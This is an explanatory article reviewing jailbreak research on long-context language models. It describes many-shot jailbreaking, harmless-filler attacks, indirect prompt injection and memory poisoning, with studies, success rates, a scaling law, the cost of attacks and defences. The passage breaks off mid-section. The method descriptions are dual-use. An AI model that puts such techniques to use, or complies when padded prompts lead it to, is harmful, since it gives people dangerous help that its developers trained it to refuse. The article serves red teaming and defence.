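# Attacks on long-context AI models, and why red teaming needs new ones

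## What a long context is and who can put hostile text into it

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. The text it works from is its context. In early 2023 a context was a few pages long. Today it can be as long as several long books, and this growth has brought attacks that work only on long inputs, or work better on them. An attacker may fill the input with examples of an assistant behaving badly, bury a request in harmless prose, scatter it in pieces, spread it over a long conversation, or leave it in a document that the model will open later. Most of the terms for these attacks predate long contexts.

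Developers try to stop their models from helping with things like fraud or weapons, mainly through *refusal training*. After a model has learned to write, they train it further to decline harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to fulfil a request its developers trained it to refuse. The person who types a jailbreak wants the harmful answer. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the user is more likely to be the victim. Someone else puts hostile instructions into material the model reads, such as a web page or a tool result, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

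Many services add a *safety classifier*, or guardrail, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 comes with classifiers that can decline a request. An attack on a product like Fable 5 has to get past both the main model and a classifier, and the two may not handle a long input equally well.

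*Red teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), specialist teams from outside the model's development group do this by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement says the company also runs automated attackers against its own models. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does the harmful thing, as scored by a judge (often another language model). Some papers instead report the *non-refusal rate*, which counts every attempt the model does not refuse, whether or not its answer is harmful. The two rates may be close on short prompts but can differ widely on long ones, because a model that has lost track of the prompt neither refuses nor does anything useful.

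### How windows grew, and what fills them

Models read text in *tokens*, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or short phrases. IBM's *What is a context window?* puts English at roughly 1.5 tokens a word. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils 5X Expansion for Claude’s Prompt Window*, a million tokens come to about 750,000 words, or about 1.3 tokens a word, which is the more common rule of thumb. Other languages can need far more tokens. IBM cites a sentence that took over seven times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, although the Telugu version had fewer characters.

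The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The developer's instructions, earlier messages, attached documents, and tool results all count towards it, and usually the answer does too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000. The difference is the 128,000 tokens the model can write in reply.

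A typical commercial chat model of early 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens. That is enough for one research paper, according to *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025). A window of between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens can hold a detective novel of several hundred pages, and one of 512,000 can hold *Ulysses*. Open models went from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to 2 million in February 2024, when researchers used a method that extends a model's window beyond the lengths it was trained on. Commercial products took longer. The programmer Simon Willison recorded a limit of 1,047,576 input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family in 2025, and in August of that year Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's window from 200,000 tokens to a million. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, the race for longer windows ended in early 2026, with five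 frontier models at one million tokens. All four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, including the cheapest, now have million-token windows.

The size of the largest available context window depends on what counts as available. In late November 2026, LLM Reference's *Best Long Context LLMs (2026)* (2026) ranked LTM-2-mini, from a company named Magic, first with 100 million tokens, but listed no price for it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was second with 10 million. LMMarketCap's *Large Context Window AI Models*, another third-party list, gives Scout 1.3 million and ranks xAI's Grok 4.20 first with 2 million. The two figures for Scout may differ because one is what Meta claims and the other is what hosting companies serve. For most customers, the practical range is one to two million tokens.

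Few people type that much, but agents can reach that length in the course of ordinary work. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It searches, opens files, runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each call and result is added to the context. At 4,000 tokens a step, 250 steps fill a million-token window. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic promoted its 2025 expansion partly for this use, so that an agent could keep hundreds of tool calls in context along with its tool definitions and the documentation it works from.

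When the context window is full, the system has to cut or summarise text. OpenAI calls the summarising compaction and concedes that each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, its coding tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Anthropic likewise says Fable 5 uses its own notes to work across millions of tokens, and reports that persistent file-based memory improved the model's play in a card game. These methods help with long jobs, but they also mean that text from any source can return to the context hours later, after the window that first held it has closed.

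### Advertised length and usable length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. In the classic demonstration, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing an answer to different places in a long input. Models did best when the passage was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle.

Newer models have improved a lot, but unevenly. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish scores on their own version of a retrieval test named MRCR. In its "8-needle" form, a long artificial conversation contains eight near-identical requests, each with its own answer, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.8% and 54.0%. The comparison between lengths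 is a bit rough because the 128,000 figures are averages and the one-million figures were measured at a single length. On OpenAI's version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% at 512,000 to a million, while GPT-6 Astra fell only from 100% to 96.3%. If the companies' own measurements are right, the best current model has nearly closed the gap for plain retrieval, but models still in wide use have not.

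Retrieval is easier than a task with many steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant material to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tool-using tasks and harmless counterparts. They added up to 200,000 tokens, and in one case 800,000. They used the easiest version of each task, with a hint and step-by-step instructions, which every model could do without padding, so a drop in the score should come from the length rather than the difficulty of the task.

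With 200,000 random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless jobs fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its advertised window is 2 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points at 200,000 tokens, which is puzzling because the paper lists its window as 128,000. In the two models on which the team compared positions, padding before the task lowered scores less than padding after it. The team suggests this is probably because padding before the task leaves the instructions close to the work, while padding after it puts a long gap between them.

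Refusal rates also changed, but in opposite directions for the two models. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, though the results section describes only a halving. Either way, Grok refused much less often at a context length where it could no longer finish harmless tasks, so it cannot have completed most of the harmful tasks it stopped refusing.

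It is uncertain how far this carries over to the models of late 2026. The four models in the study date from 2025, and one is a budget model. Random tokens are also harsher padding than real documents, and GPT-4.1-nano did better when the padding was coherent prose. Astra's retrieval scores are a reason to expect it to do better, but retrieving a passage is a different skill from carrying out a task over a long context.

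### The arithmetic of attention

Part of the explanation may be how these models weigh what they read. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are built around a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model scores every token in view for relevance. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives every token a share and makes the shares add up to one.

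Suppose that m tokens matter, that n tokens are filler, and that each relevant token scores s points higher than each filler token. Setting the filler's score to zero, each filler token counts as 1 and each relevant token as e^s, so the relevant text receives

share = m·e^s / (m·e^s + n)

If 50 relevant tokens, about two sentences, each have an advantage of 5 over filler, each counts as much as e^5, or about 148, filler tokens. Together they count as much as roughly 7,400. They receive 88% of the attention when there are 1,000 tokens of filler, about 7% when there are 100,000, and less than 1% when there are a million. This drop is called *dilution*, and it happens because there is more filler, even though the two sentences and their relevance scores stay the same.

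By the same expression, the advantage s has to rise by the natural logarithm of 100, from 5 to about 9.6, to hold the share at 88% while the filler grows a hundredfold. Repetition also works, because doubling m offsets doubling n. A developer can use this to reinforce a rule by restating it late in a long context, as can an attacker who says the same thing many times.

This toy model has one attention head, the unit that computes one such set of shares. A real model has many heads in each of many layers, and some can focus on a single token among hundreds of thousands. Training can also raise s, and Astra's scores at up to a million tokens suggest it has done so for retrieval. Whether it has also done so for noticing harm is an empirical question, and the later section on safety classifiers covers the measurements.

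Dilution can also hurt the attacker. The 50 tokens might be a harmful sentence that a classifier ought to catch, or the developer's rule against answering it, but they might also be the attacker's own request, which the model has to find before it can obey. Padding helps an attacker only when it weakens the defence more than it weakens the request, and in Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens it seems to have defeated both.

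### Three attackers

Whether an attacker can exploit any of this depends on where in the context they can write. Three positions cover most cases, and they give the attacker quite different amounts of control.

| Attacker | Length | Position | Order | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Up to the maximum input | Anywhere after the developer's instructions | Full control over their own messages | As much as they will pay for |
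| Someone who writes material the model will read | As much as the tool passes on | Wherever the agent happens to open it | Within their own text only | Within one text, or across several |
| Someone who writes to stored memory | Often short records | Wherever the system loads memory in a later session | Usually none | Several records, or one that the system loads again and again |

Users have by far the most control over what goes into the context. A person who reaches the model through a programming interface can often supply an entire conversation, including replies the model never wrote. This is why many-shot attacks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, come mainly from users. Cost is the main limit on these attacks, but a weak one. At OpenAI's list prices, which double the input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, an attacker or a red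 team pays about $18 for one full-length input to GPT-6 Astra. A repeat that reuses cached text costs about a tenth of that.

An attacker who plants text in a web page, an email or a code comment usually cannot see the rest of the context or know whether the agent will read that text at its third step or its three-hundredth. But the attacker may not need to write much. In a long session, the agent's own work fills most of the context, and the victim pays for that work. If the agent reads the hostile text late in the session, the text sits close to the agent's next action, while the user's instructions are far behind.

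*Memory poisoning* is the planting of false or hostile records in what an agent stores and later reads back. The attacker has nearly no control over where the text will appear in the context, but the text can outlast the session that let it in. The attacker does not always need direct access to the store. If an agent takes notes on what it reads, text from a stranger's web page can end up in them, and if several people share an assistant, one user's messages may become part of another user's memory. An innocent user can also paste in a hostile document, so that the attacker's text enters the conversation as part of the user's message. A classifier that screens only user messages will receive that document, but not a page the agent fetched or a note it wrote last week.

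## Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance

A many-shot attack puts hundreds of invented examples of compliance before the attacker's real request. It relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern, which is also one of the model's most useful traits.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends on an English word, the model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its context without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call each example a shot, so a prompt with a handful of examples is few-shot and one with hundreds is many-shot.

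Long context windows made many-shot prompts practical. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples in a prompt from a few to hundreds or thousands and found significant gains on a wide variety of ordinary tasks. Honest users therefore have a reason to send such prompts. For example, a company might paste in 500 old support tickets, each with the right label, and ask the model to label the next one. A defence that made the model ignore long runs of examples would spoil that use.

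### From 5 examples to 256

Earlier researchers had tried jailbreaks with a few examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried hundreds. Much of the team worked at Anthropic, and their main target was the company's 2023 model, Claude 2.0. They tested requests for harmful help, such as with weapons or disinformation, and yes-or-no questions about traits like psychopathy. They also tried to get the model to answer harmless questions with insults.

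The attack did not work at all on harmful requests with 5 examples, but it worked consistently with 256, across violent or hateful material, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts contained 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens. At that length, about 15 examples would have fit in the 4,000-token window of early 2023, and about 3,400 would fit in the maximum input of GPT-6 Astra.

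On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough to get the "harmful" answer from all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. That is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because the answer is a single word. For the harmful requests, a refusal classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded, so the success rates are closer to non-refusal rates than to a measure of how much the answers would have helped anyone.

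A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and known jailbreaks. On Claude 2.0, the many-shot attack again beat every other method in the collection, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper calls this an unofficial replication.

The attack can help someone who doesn't already know the answer they want, because the examples can come from other harmful subjects if they are varied enough. The team tested this with requests about deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as a set that included it. The same pattern held for most of the other categories they tried. Variety may matter because a broad set of examples shows an assistant that refuses nothing, rather than one with a single bad habit. The examples may not even need to be harmful. *What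 Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that harmless ones, even a single one repeated, worked very well on Llama models.

### A law for how success grows

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength followed a simple curve on every task they tried:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many requests. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive, and a smaller value means a stronger attack.

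C sets the height of the curve. With one example, the left side equals C + K. The exponent α measures how fast the model learns from the examples. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K remains no matter how many examples the prompt contains, so the typical probability of a harmful answer cannot rise above e^(−K).

When K is zero, the law becomes a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. The line's height depends on C and its steepness on α, which is why papers on this attack use the terms "intercept" and "slope".

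An invented case shows how much it matters which of the three numbers a defence changes. One model has C = 8, α = 0.4 and K = 0. At 4 examples, the right side is 8 × 4^(−0.4), or about 4.6, and e^(−4.6) is about 1%. At 256 examples, the right side is about 0.87, and e^(−0.87) is about 42%. The table compares this model with three others that each differ from it in one number.

| Model | 4 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples | 1,450 examples |
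|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.4, K = 0 | 1% | 22% | 42% | 65% |
| C doubled to 16 | 0.01% | 5% | 18% | 42% |
| α halved to 0.2 | 0.2% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| K raised to 3 | 0.05% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Doubling C reduces the attack's chances most in the first column, by a factor of a hundred, but it only raises the number of examples needed for a 42% success rate from 256 to about 1,450. Halving α raises that number to about 65,500, which at 270 tokens per example would need a window of nearly 18 million tokens. With K at 3, the attack never succeeds more than 5% of the time. A team that tested these four models only with short prompts would pick the one with doubled C, even though the other two changes protect better against long prompts.

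The law gives P, the probability of one particular answer. This is not quite the attack's success rate, because a long answer has many possible wordings, each very unlikely. For written-out answers, the measured values on the left side ran from about 100 to over 500, even on tasks where the attack often succeeded. The percentages in the table fit cases like the psychopathy questions, where the answer is one word. For longer answers, the law shows the trend, but a developer still has to sample answers to learn how often the attack succeeds.

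### Why log-probabilities show the trend first

Sampling has a weakness too, because small samples usually miss rare events. Suppose a red team tests the model with C = 16 and draws 200 answers at each prompt length. The chance that an answer is harmful is about 1 in 9 million with one example and about 1 in 10,000 with four. The attack has become nearly a thousand times more likely to succeed, but the team will almost certainly see only refusals at both lengths and may conclude that extra examples make no difference.

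The left side of the law has dropped from 16 to 9.2. The team measures it by taking an answer written beforehand and reading off the probability the model assigns to each token, so it does not have to wait for the model to produce a harmful answer. With a few of these measurements on short prompts, the team can draw the line and estimate the length at which the attack would start to succeed.

This needs an interface that returns probabilities, which not every developer offers. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of that comparison for this reason. Outside testers who see only the answers' text may have to run the long prompts themselves.

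### Why the examples work

The same kind of curve appeared on tests unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is ordinary in-context learning from harmful examples. They also analysed a simplified model of *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came after it. Two such mechanisms produced similar power laws in theory, but the team did not check whether real models use them.

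If this is right, better learners should be easier to attack. The team compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that, on many tasks, larger models had a larger α and needed fewer examples. In the invented case, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 would cut the number of examples needed to reach 42% from 256 to about 84. These models came from one family and had similar training, so the result doesn't show that a large model from 2026 is easier to attack than a small one from 2023, but it does mean that safety training has more to overcome as models improve.

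*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) offers a somewhat different explanation. In its account, a model assigns weights to several hypotheses about the text it is continuing, and each example shifts those weights. One hypothesis might be that the text comes from a careful assistant, and another that it comes from an assistant that will answer anything. Refusal training may do little more than give the second hypothesis a very low starting weight. If its odds start at one in a million and each example doubles them, 20 examples make it about as likely as the first.

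The paper tested part of this on models trained on artificial text. Fine-tuning changed the models' knowledge of each kind of text by about the same amount at every size, but it moved the starting weights much less in the larger models. If chat models behave the same way, this could be another reason why larger models are easier to attack. In that experiment, the Bayesian curve fitted the data slightly worse than its rivals, so it is not a clear replacement for the power law.

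### Training against the attack

Developers want refusal training to lower the exponent α or raise K. In their 2024 experiments, Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Both methods raised the intercept, so the attack needed more examples, but α and K changed little.

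The team then trained on the attack itself, pairing many-shot prompts of up to ten examples with harmless answers. They tested the supervised version on prompts with up to 30 examples. Both training methods gave the same result, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes as merely delaying the jailbreak.

The paper acknowledges that this delay might protect a model with a fixed context window, if the window is too short to hold the extra examples. But windows have grown since then. In the invented case, the 1,450 examples needed after C doubles would take about 390,000 tokens, far more than Claude 2.0 could read but well under half of the million-token windows now common. The team also found that adding a second, unrelated jailbreak to the examples raised the success rate at every length tested, so an attacker can offset some of the training's effect.

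*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported a much better outcome a few months later. Meta fine-tuned its models on safe answers that followed unsafe examples, which it said "effectively" neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples. However, the final request in Meta's test was unrelated to the examples before it. This might make the attack harder, as it did in the Claude experiments when the examples were narrow.

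In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) then attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from the same family, using final requests from the same dataset as the examples. The released model was still easy to jailbreak, so either Meta's fix does not cover this version of the attack or it worked less well on the small model.

They tried two defences, separately and together. The first was *input sanitisation*, in which the service removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of attacks followed by a proper answer, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented ones. Training prompts contained from 8 to 65 examples of bad behaviour,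 compared with the ten used in 2024.

The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judges, classified as inappropriate. Each prompt contained 48 examples, or 28 in the third dataset.

| Dataset | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
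| Harmful requests, third set | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The other judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed to within a few points except on insults with sanitisation alone, where it counted 54%.

These results contradict the 2024 paper in two ways. First, fine-tuning flattened the slope as well as raising the intercept, and on three of the four datasets extra examples no longer helped the attacker. Second, sanitisation did much better than the earlier work suggests. When Anil and colleagues relabelled the speakers in their prompts, the slope stayed the same and the attack seemed to get a little stronger.

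Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the invented markers in their training data. They report that without these markers, the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training data. They suspect that sanitisation worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to interpret unfamiliar markers, so a larger model might benefit less from it. The range of prompt lengths may also matter, since they trained on prompts at least as long as the ones they tested, while the 2024 team trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30.

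On the first set of harmful requests, however, the slope flattened but did not disappear, and the paper projects that the tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The test could not go that far because the paper puts the model's window at 8,192 tokens. Tuning that fails at 32,000 tokens would not protect a model with a million-token window. The projection is rough, and training on longer attacks might make the tuned model hold up against more examples, but nobody has shown in this setting that a slope that is flat at 48 examples stays flat at 3,000.

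### What the fix cost

If the attack works through in-context learning, a model trained to resist it might also learn less from honest examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle that gives no instructions. The model sees strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "odds" and "evens", and has to work out the rule from up to 64 examples. The tuned model did as well as the original. Its scores on a standard test of conversation did not change significantly, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

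The tuned model did slightly worse in long everyday conversations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies at the end of real users' chats, it preferred the original 53% of the time and the tuned one 22%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 53% and 18%. Neither judge rated the tuned model's replies as inappropriate when shown them alone. The team thought the tuned model had lost some of the original's explanatory style and tendency to use lists, and expects more varied training conversations to fix this. That seems plausible for a loss of style, but a single puzzle is weak evidence that in-context learning survived in general. A developer would want to repeat the check on the long, example-heavy tasks that customers run.

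### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A service can also alter a suspicious prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such changes on requests about deception, using prompts that contained 205 examples of compliance. Starting the prompt with examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

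The refusals may have failed because they were outnumbered and far from the final question, while the closing warning directly followed that question. This would fit the way attention is divided across a prompt, where a rule can regain its share of attention if the developer restates it late. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not separate the effects of the two warnings.

Anthropic presents the drop to 2% as an example of methods that classify and modify prompts. The 2% comes from the warnings, and neither the company nor the paper gives a figure for the classifying step. The team also did not measure how the warnings affected honest requests. A service that added them to every long prompt would caution many innocent users, and classifying prompts first would limit that.

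A plain many-shot prompt should be fairly easy to classify because nearly all of its text is harmful. A classifier might miss a single bad sentence in a long document, but even a small part of a many-shot prompt would probably contain several harmful examples. Prompts with harmless examples, which worked on Llama models, would be harder to detect because only the final request reveals the attack.

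### The attack on current models

Neither research papers nor the system cards that developers publish with new models seem to report a success rate for the many-shot attack on a frontier model of late 2026. The 61% rate on Claude 2.0 is historical. Researchers have kept studying the attack, but mostly on smaller or older models. *PANDAS* describes a stronger version that targets open models.

The broad tests of 2026 give only indirect evidence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but this figure pools every attack and every model. Models differed widely, and Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

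*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A many-shot attack as reliable as the one on Claude 2.0 might well count as universal, so the results are mildly reassuring for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the headline counts don't include results for individual methods, and a search limited to short prompts would miss an attack that starts to work at 256 examples.

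Tests with only a few examples are even less informative. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on GPT-5.4, but five examples did not work on Claude 2.0 either. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), human red teamers also tried few-shot attacks on a classifier-guarded model, but these were not one of the two strategies that dominated the most serious reports.

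The plain attack is probably much weaker now against the best-defended products. Anthropic briefed other developers before it published, and said in April 2024 that it had already put some defences in place. Developers have since had more than two years to train against the attack, and products such as Fable 5 now have classifiers as well. But context windows have grown more than tenfold since Claude 2.0 and models have become better at learning from examples, both of which could help the attack. A developer could settle the question for its own model by publishing the attack's success rate at 5, 256 and 3,000 examples, with the classifiers on and off.

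## Attacks that surround a harmful request with harmless text

In a filler attack, the attacker surrounds a harmful request with pages of harmless text, such as essays, encyclopaedia articles or even nonsense. If this works, it shows that length alone can weaken refusal. The attack is also harder to recognise than a plain many-shot prompt, which is mostly harmful text, because a filter that searches for harmful text has only a sentence or two to find.

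Experimental results so far are mixed. Filler more than doubled the attack success rate on one small open model, hardly changed it on a commercial one, and made another model refuse more often. Some effects that researchers have attributed to length also have other likely causes.

### Three studies of filler

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested NINJA, an attack that puts the harmful request first and follows it with harmless passages on the same subject. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* compared many kinds of filler, including harmless examples, which worked well on Llama models. Hadeliya and colleagues padded the tasks given to tool-using agents.

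| | *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* | Shah and colleagues | Hadeliya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok 4 Fast |
| Length | Up to 128,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens in the position test | Up to 200,000 tokens, and 800,000 in one run |
| Filler | Harmful, harmless or meaningless examples; essays; dummy text | Passages on the request's subject; random web-page code | Random tokens, fiction, reference articles, other tasks |
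| Place of the request | Last | First, except in the position test | Before the filler in most tests |
| Measure | Whether the model accepted the request | Whether the answer fulfilled the request, and whether the model refused | How much of the task the agent completed, and whether it refused |

The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. If a model accepts a request but then writes something useless, the first study may count the attack as a success, while the other two would not.

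### How much the filler added

Shah's team used 80 requests from the HarmBench collection, which Anil and colleagues also used in their replication. The table compares the filler attack with the plain request, a many-shot attack, and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies.

| Model | Plain request | Filler | Many-shot | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
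| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

The result for Llama is strong evidence that harmless text can weaken refusal, because the prompt contained no harmful examples and no other jailbreak. The result for Mistral is less impressive than the paper suggests. All three attacks did worse than making the harmful request directly, and the paper calls 54.5% competitive because it beats the other two attacks.

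On Gemini 2.0 Flash, filler raised the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points, or roughly five of the 80 requests, which could be partly noise. The many-shot attack more than doubled the success rate on the same model. Many-shot prompts are long too, but since filler had only a small effect, the harmful examples probably caused most of that increase.

### Less refusal without more harm

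Shah and colleagues measured non-refusal separately, by checking whether an answer began with a phrase from a list of stock refusals. On Mistral, the non-refusal rate kept rising as they added filler, but the attack success rate fell slightly because the model was also getting worse at the harmful tasks. A red team that counted only refusals would have reported that the model became more dangerous as filler was added.

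The gap also appears in attacks that don't use filler. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), success rates for several such attacks were much lower when GPT-4 judged the answers than when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

The problem is clearest in agents because their tasks have many steps. For example, Grok 4 Fast refused less often when the padding was long, but at that length it could no longer finish even harmless tasks.

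By contrast, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often with 200,000 tokens of padding, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. It also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the lower score doesn't show that length made the model safer. At 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. For example, a model that can no longer follow its task may decline to continue, and a judge cannot determine the cause from the refusal alone.

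GPT-5 refused a very high share of harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. This is the most reassuring result in the study, but the team tested GPT-5 on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens because of the cost, so it didn't measure how well the model could work at longer lengths.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case, although the effect was small. The model kept most of its ability with long padding. As padding grew from zero to 50,000 tokens, its score on harmful tasks rose a little, perhaps because it refused slightly less often. An attacker needs refusal to weaken before ability does, as may have happened here.

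An agent can also refuse too late. In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent used at least one tool before it stopped. The team found that long contexts increased the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast. The harm may be slight if the tool only ran a search, but an agent that has copied private data has already done most of the damage. A refusal rate counts both cases as successes for the defence.

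### Success that comes and goes with length

The results in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* are very different from the steady rise that the power law for many-shot attacks describes as examples accumulate. In most of its tests, the prompt opened with a role-play jailbreak, continued with filler and ended with the harmful request. With the jailbreak and no filler, Llama-3.1-70B accepted only about 3% of requests. The table shows the results as the team added filler, with the amount of filler given in approximate tokens.

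| Filler | 250 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 47% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless examples | 83% | 90% | 45% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 66% | 52% | 68% | 32% | 21% | 85% |
| Essays | – | 21% | 91% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Meaningless Latin | – | 47% | 56% | 28% | 29% | 95% |

The paper concludes that context length is the main factor in whether an attack succeeds. Its best evidence is a test that varied the size of the examples from about 64 tokens to about 1,000. On some models, the success rate jumped near 128,000 tokens whether the prompt held 128 examples or 2,048, which suggests that the number of tokens mattered more than the number of examples.

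But the table also shows that a single harmless example of about 250 tokens raised acceptance from 3% to 83%, while 256 examples reduced it to zero, so the main danger in that row comes from short prompts. A harmless question followed by a helpful answer may have encouraged the model to play the role that the jailbreak gave it. The essays contain no such exchanges and needed thousands of tokens to have the same effect.

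The jump at 128,000 tokens was also less general than the conclusion suggests. With harmful examples of ordinary size, it was large in only two of the six main models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The other four accepted at most 14% of requests at that length, and two of them accepted none. The results do not support the paper's claim that harmless examples work better than harmful ones at every length on the Llama models, because harmful examples worked much better on the 70B model at full length.

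The effect of the filler is also hard to separate from that of the jailbreak. When the team replaced the jailbreak with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, harmful examples had almost no effect until the prompt was close to 128,000 tokens. At that length, the acceptance rate was 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama-3.1-70B. The team did not test harmless filler with the ordinary instruction, so its results don't show whether harmless text would have worked without a jailbreak.

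Filler sometimes protected the model. A published role-play jailbreak worked on Llama-3.1-70B 87% of the time with no examples, but only 6% of the time with 16 harmful examples, or about 4,000 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 97% with no examples to zero with 64. The harmful examples may have helped the models detect the attack, but success also fell when the team added a lot of harmless text after the jailbreak. Perhaps the filler weakened the jailbreak by separating it, at the start of the prompt, from the final request.

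This would explain the fall but not the recovery near 128,000 tokens, about the most these models can read. Models often work badly near that limit. The judge, GPT-4o, had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected a request that was nearly always harmful, so it may have counted some confused answers as successes. The paper has no separate measure of how useful the answers were.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its safety filters off, mostly became harder to attack as prompts grew longer. As one harmless example was repeated more times, the model's acceptance rate rose from 13% to about 29%, then fell to 3% at 512 repetitions.

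Measuring log-probabilities can reveal a many-shot attack's progress before any harmful answer appears, but the study also found that it may not predict when, or whether, the attack will begin to work. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the harmful answers kept rising with more examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths.

### Where the request goes and what surrounds it

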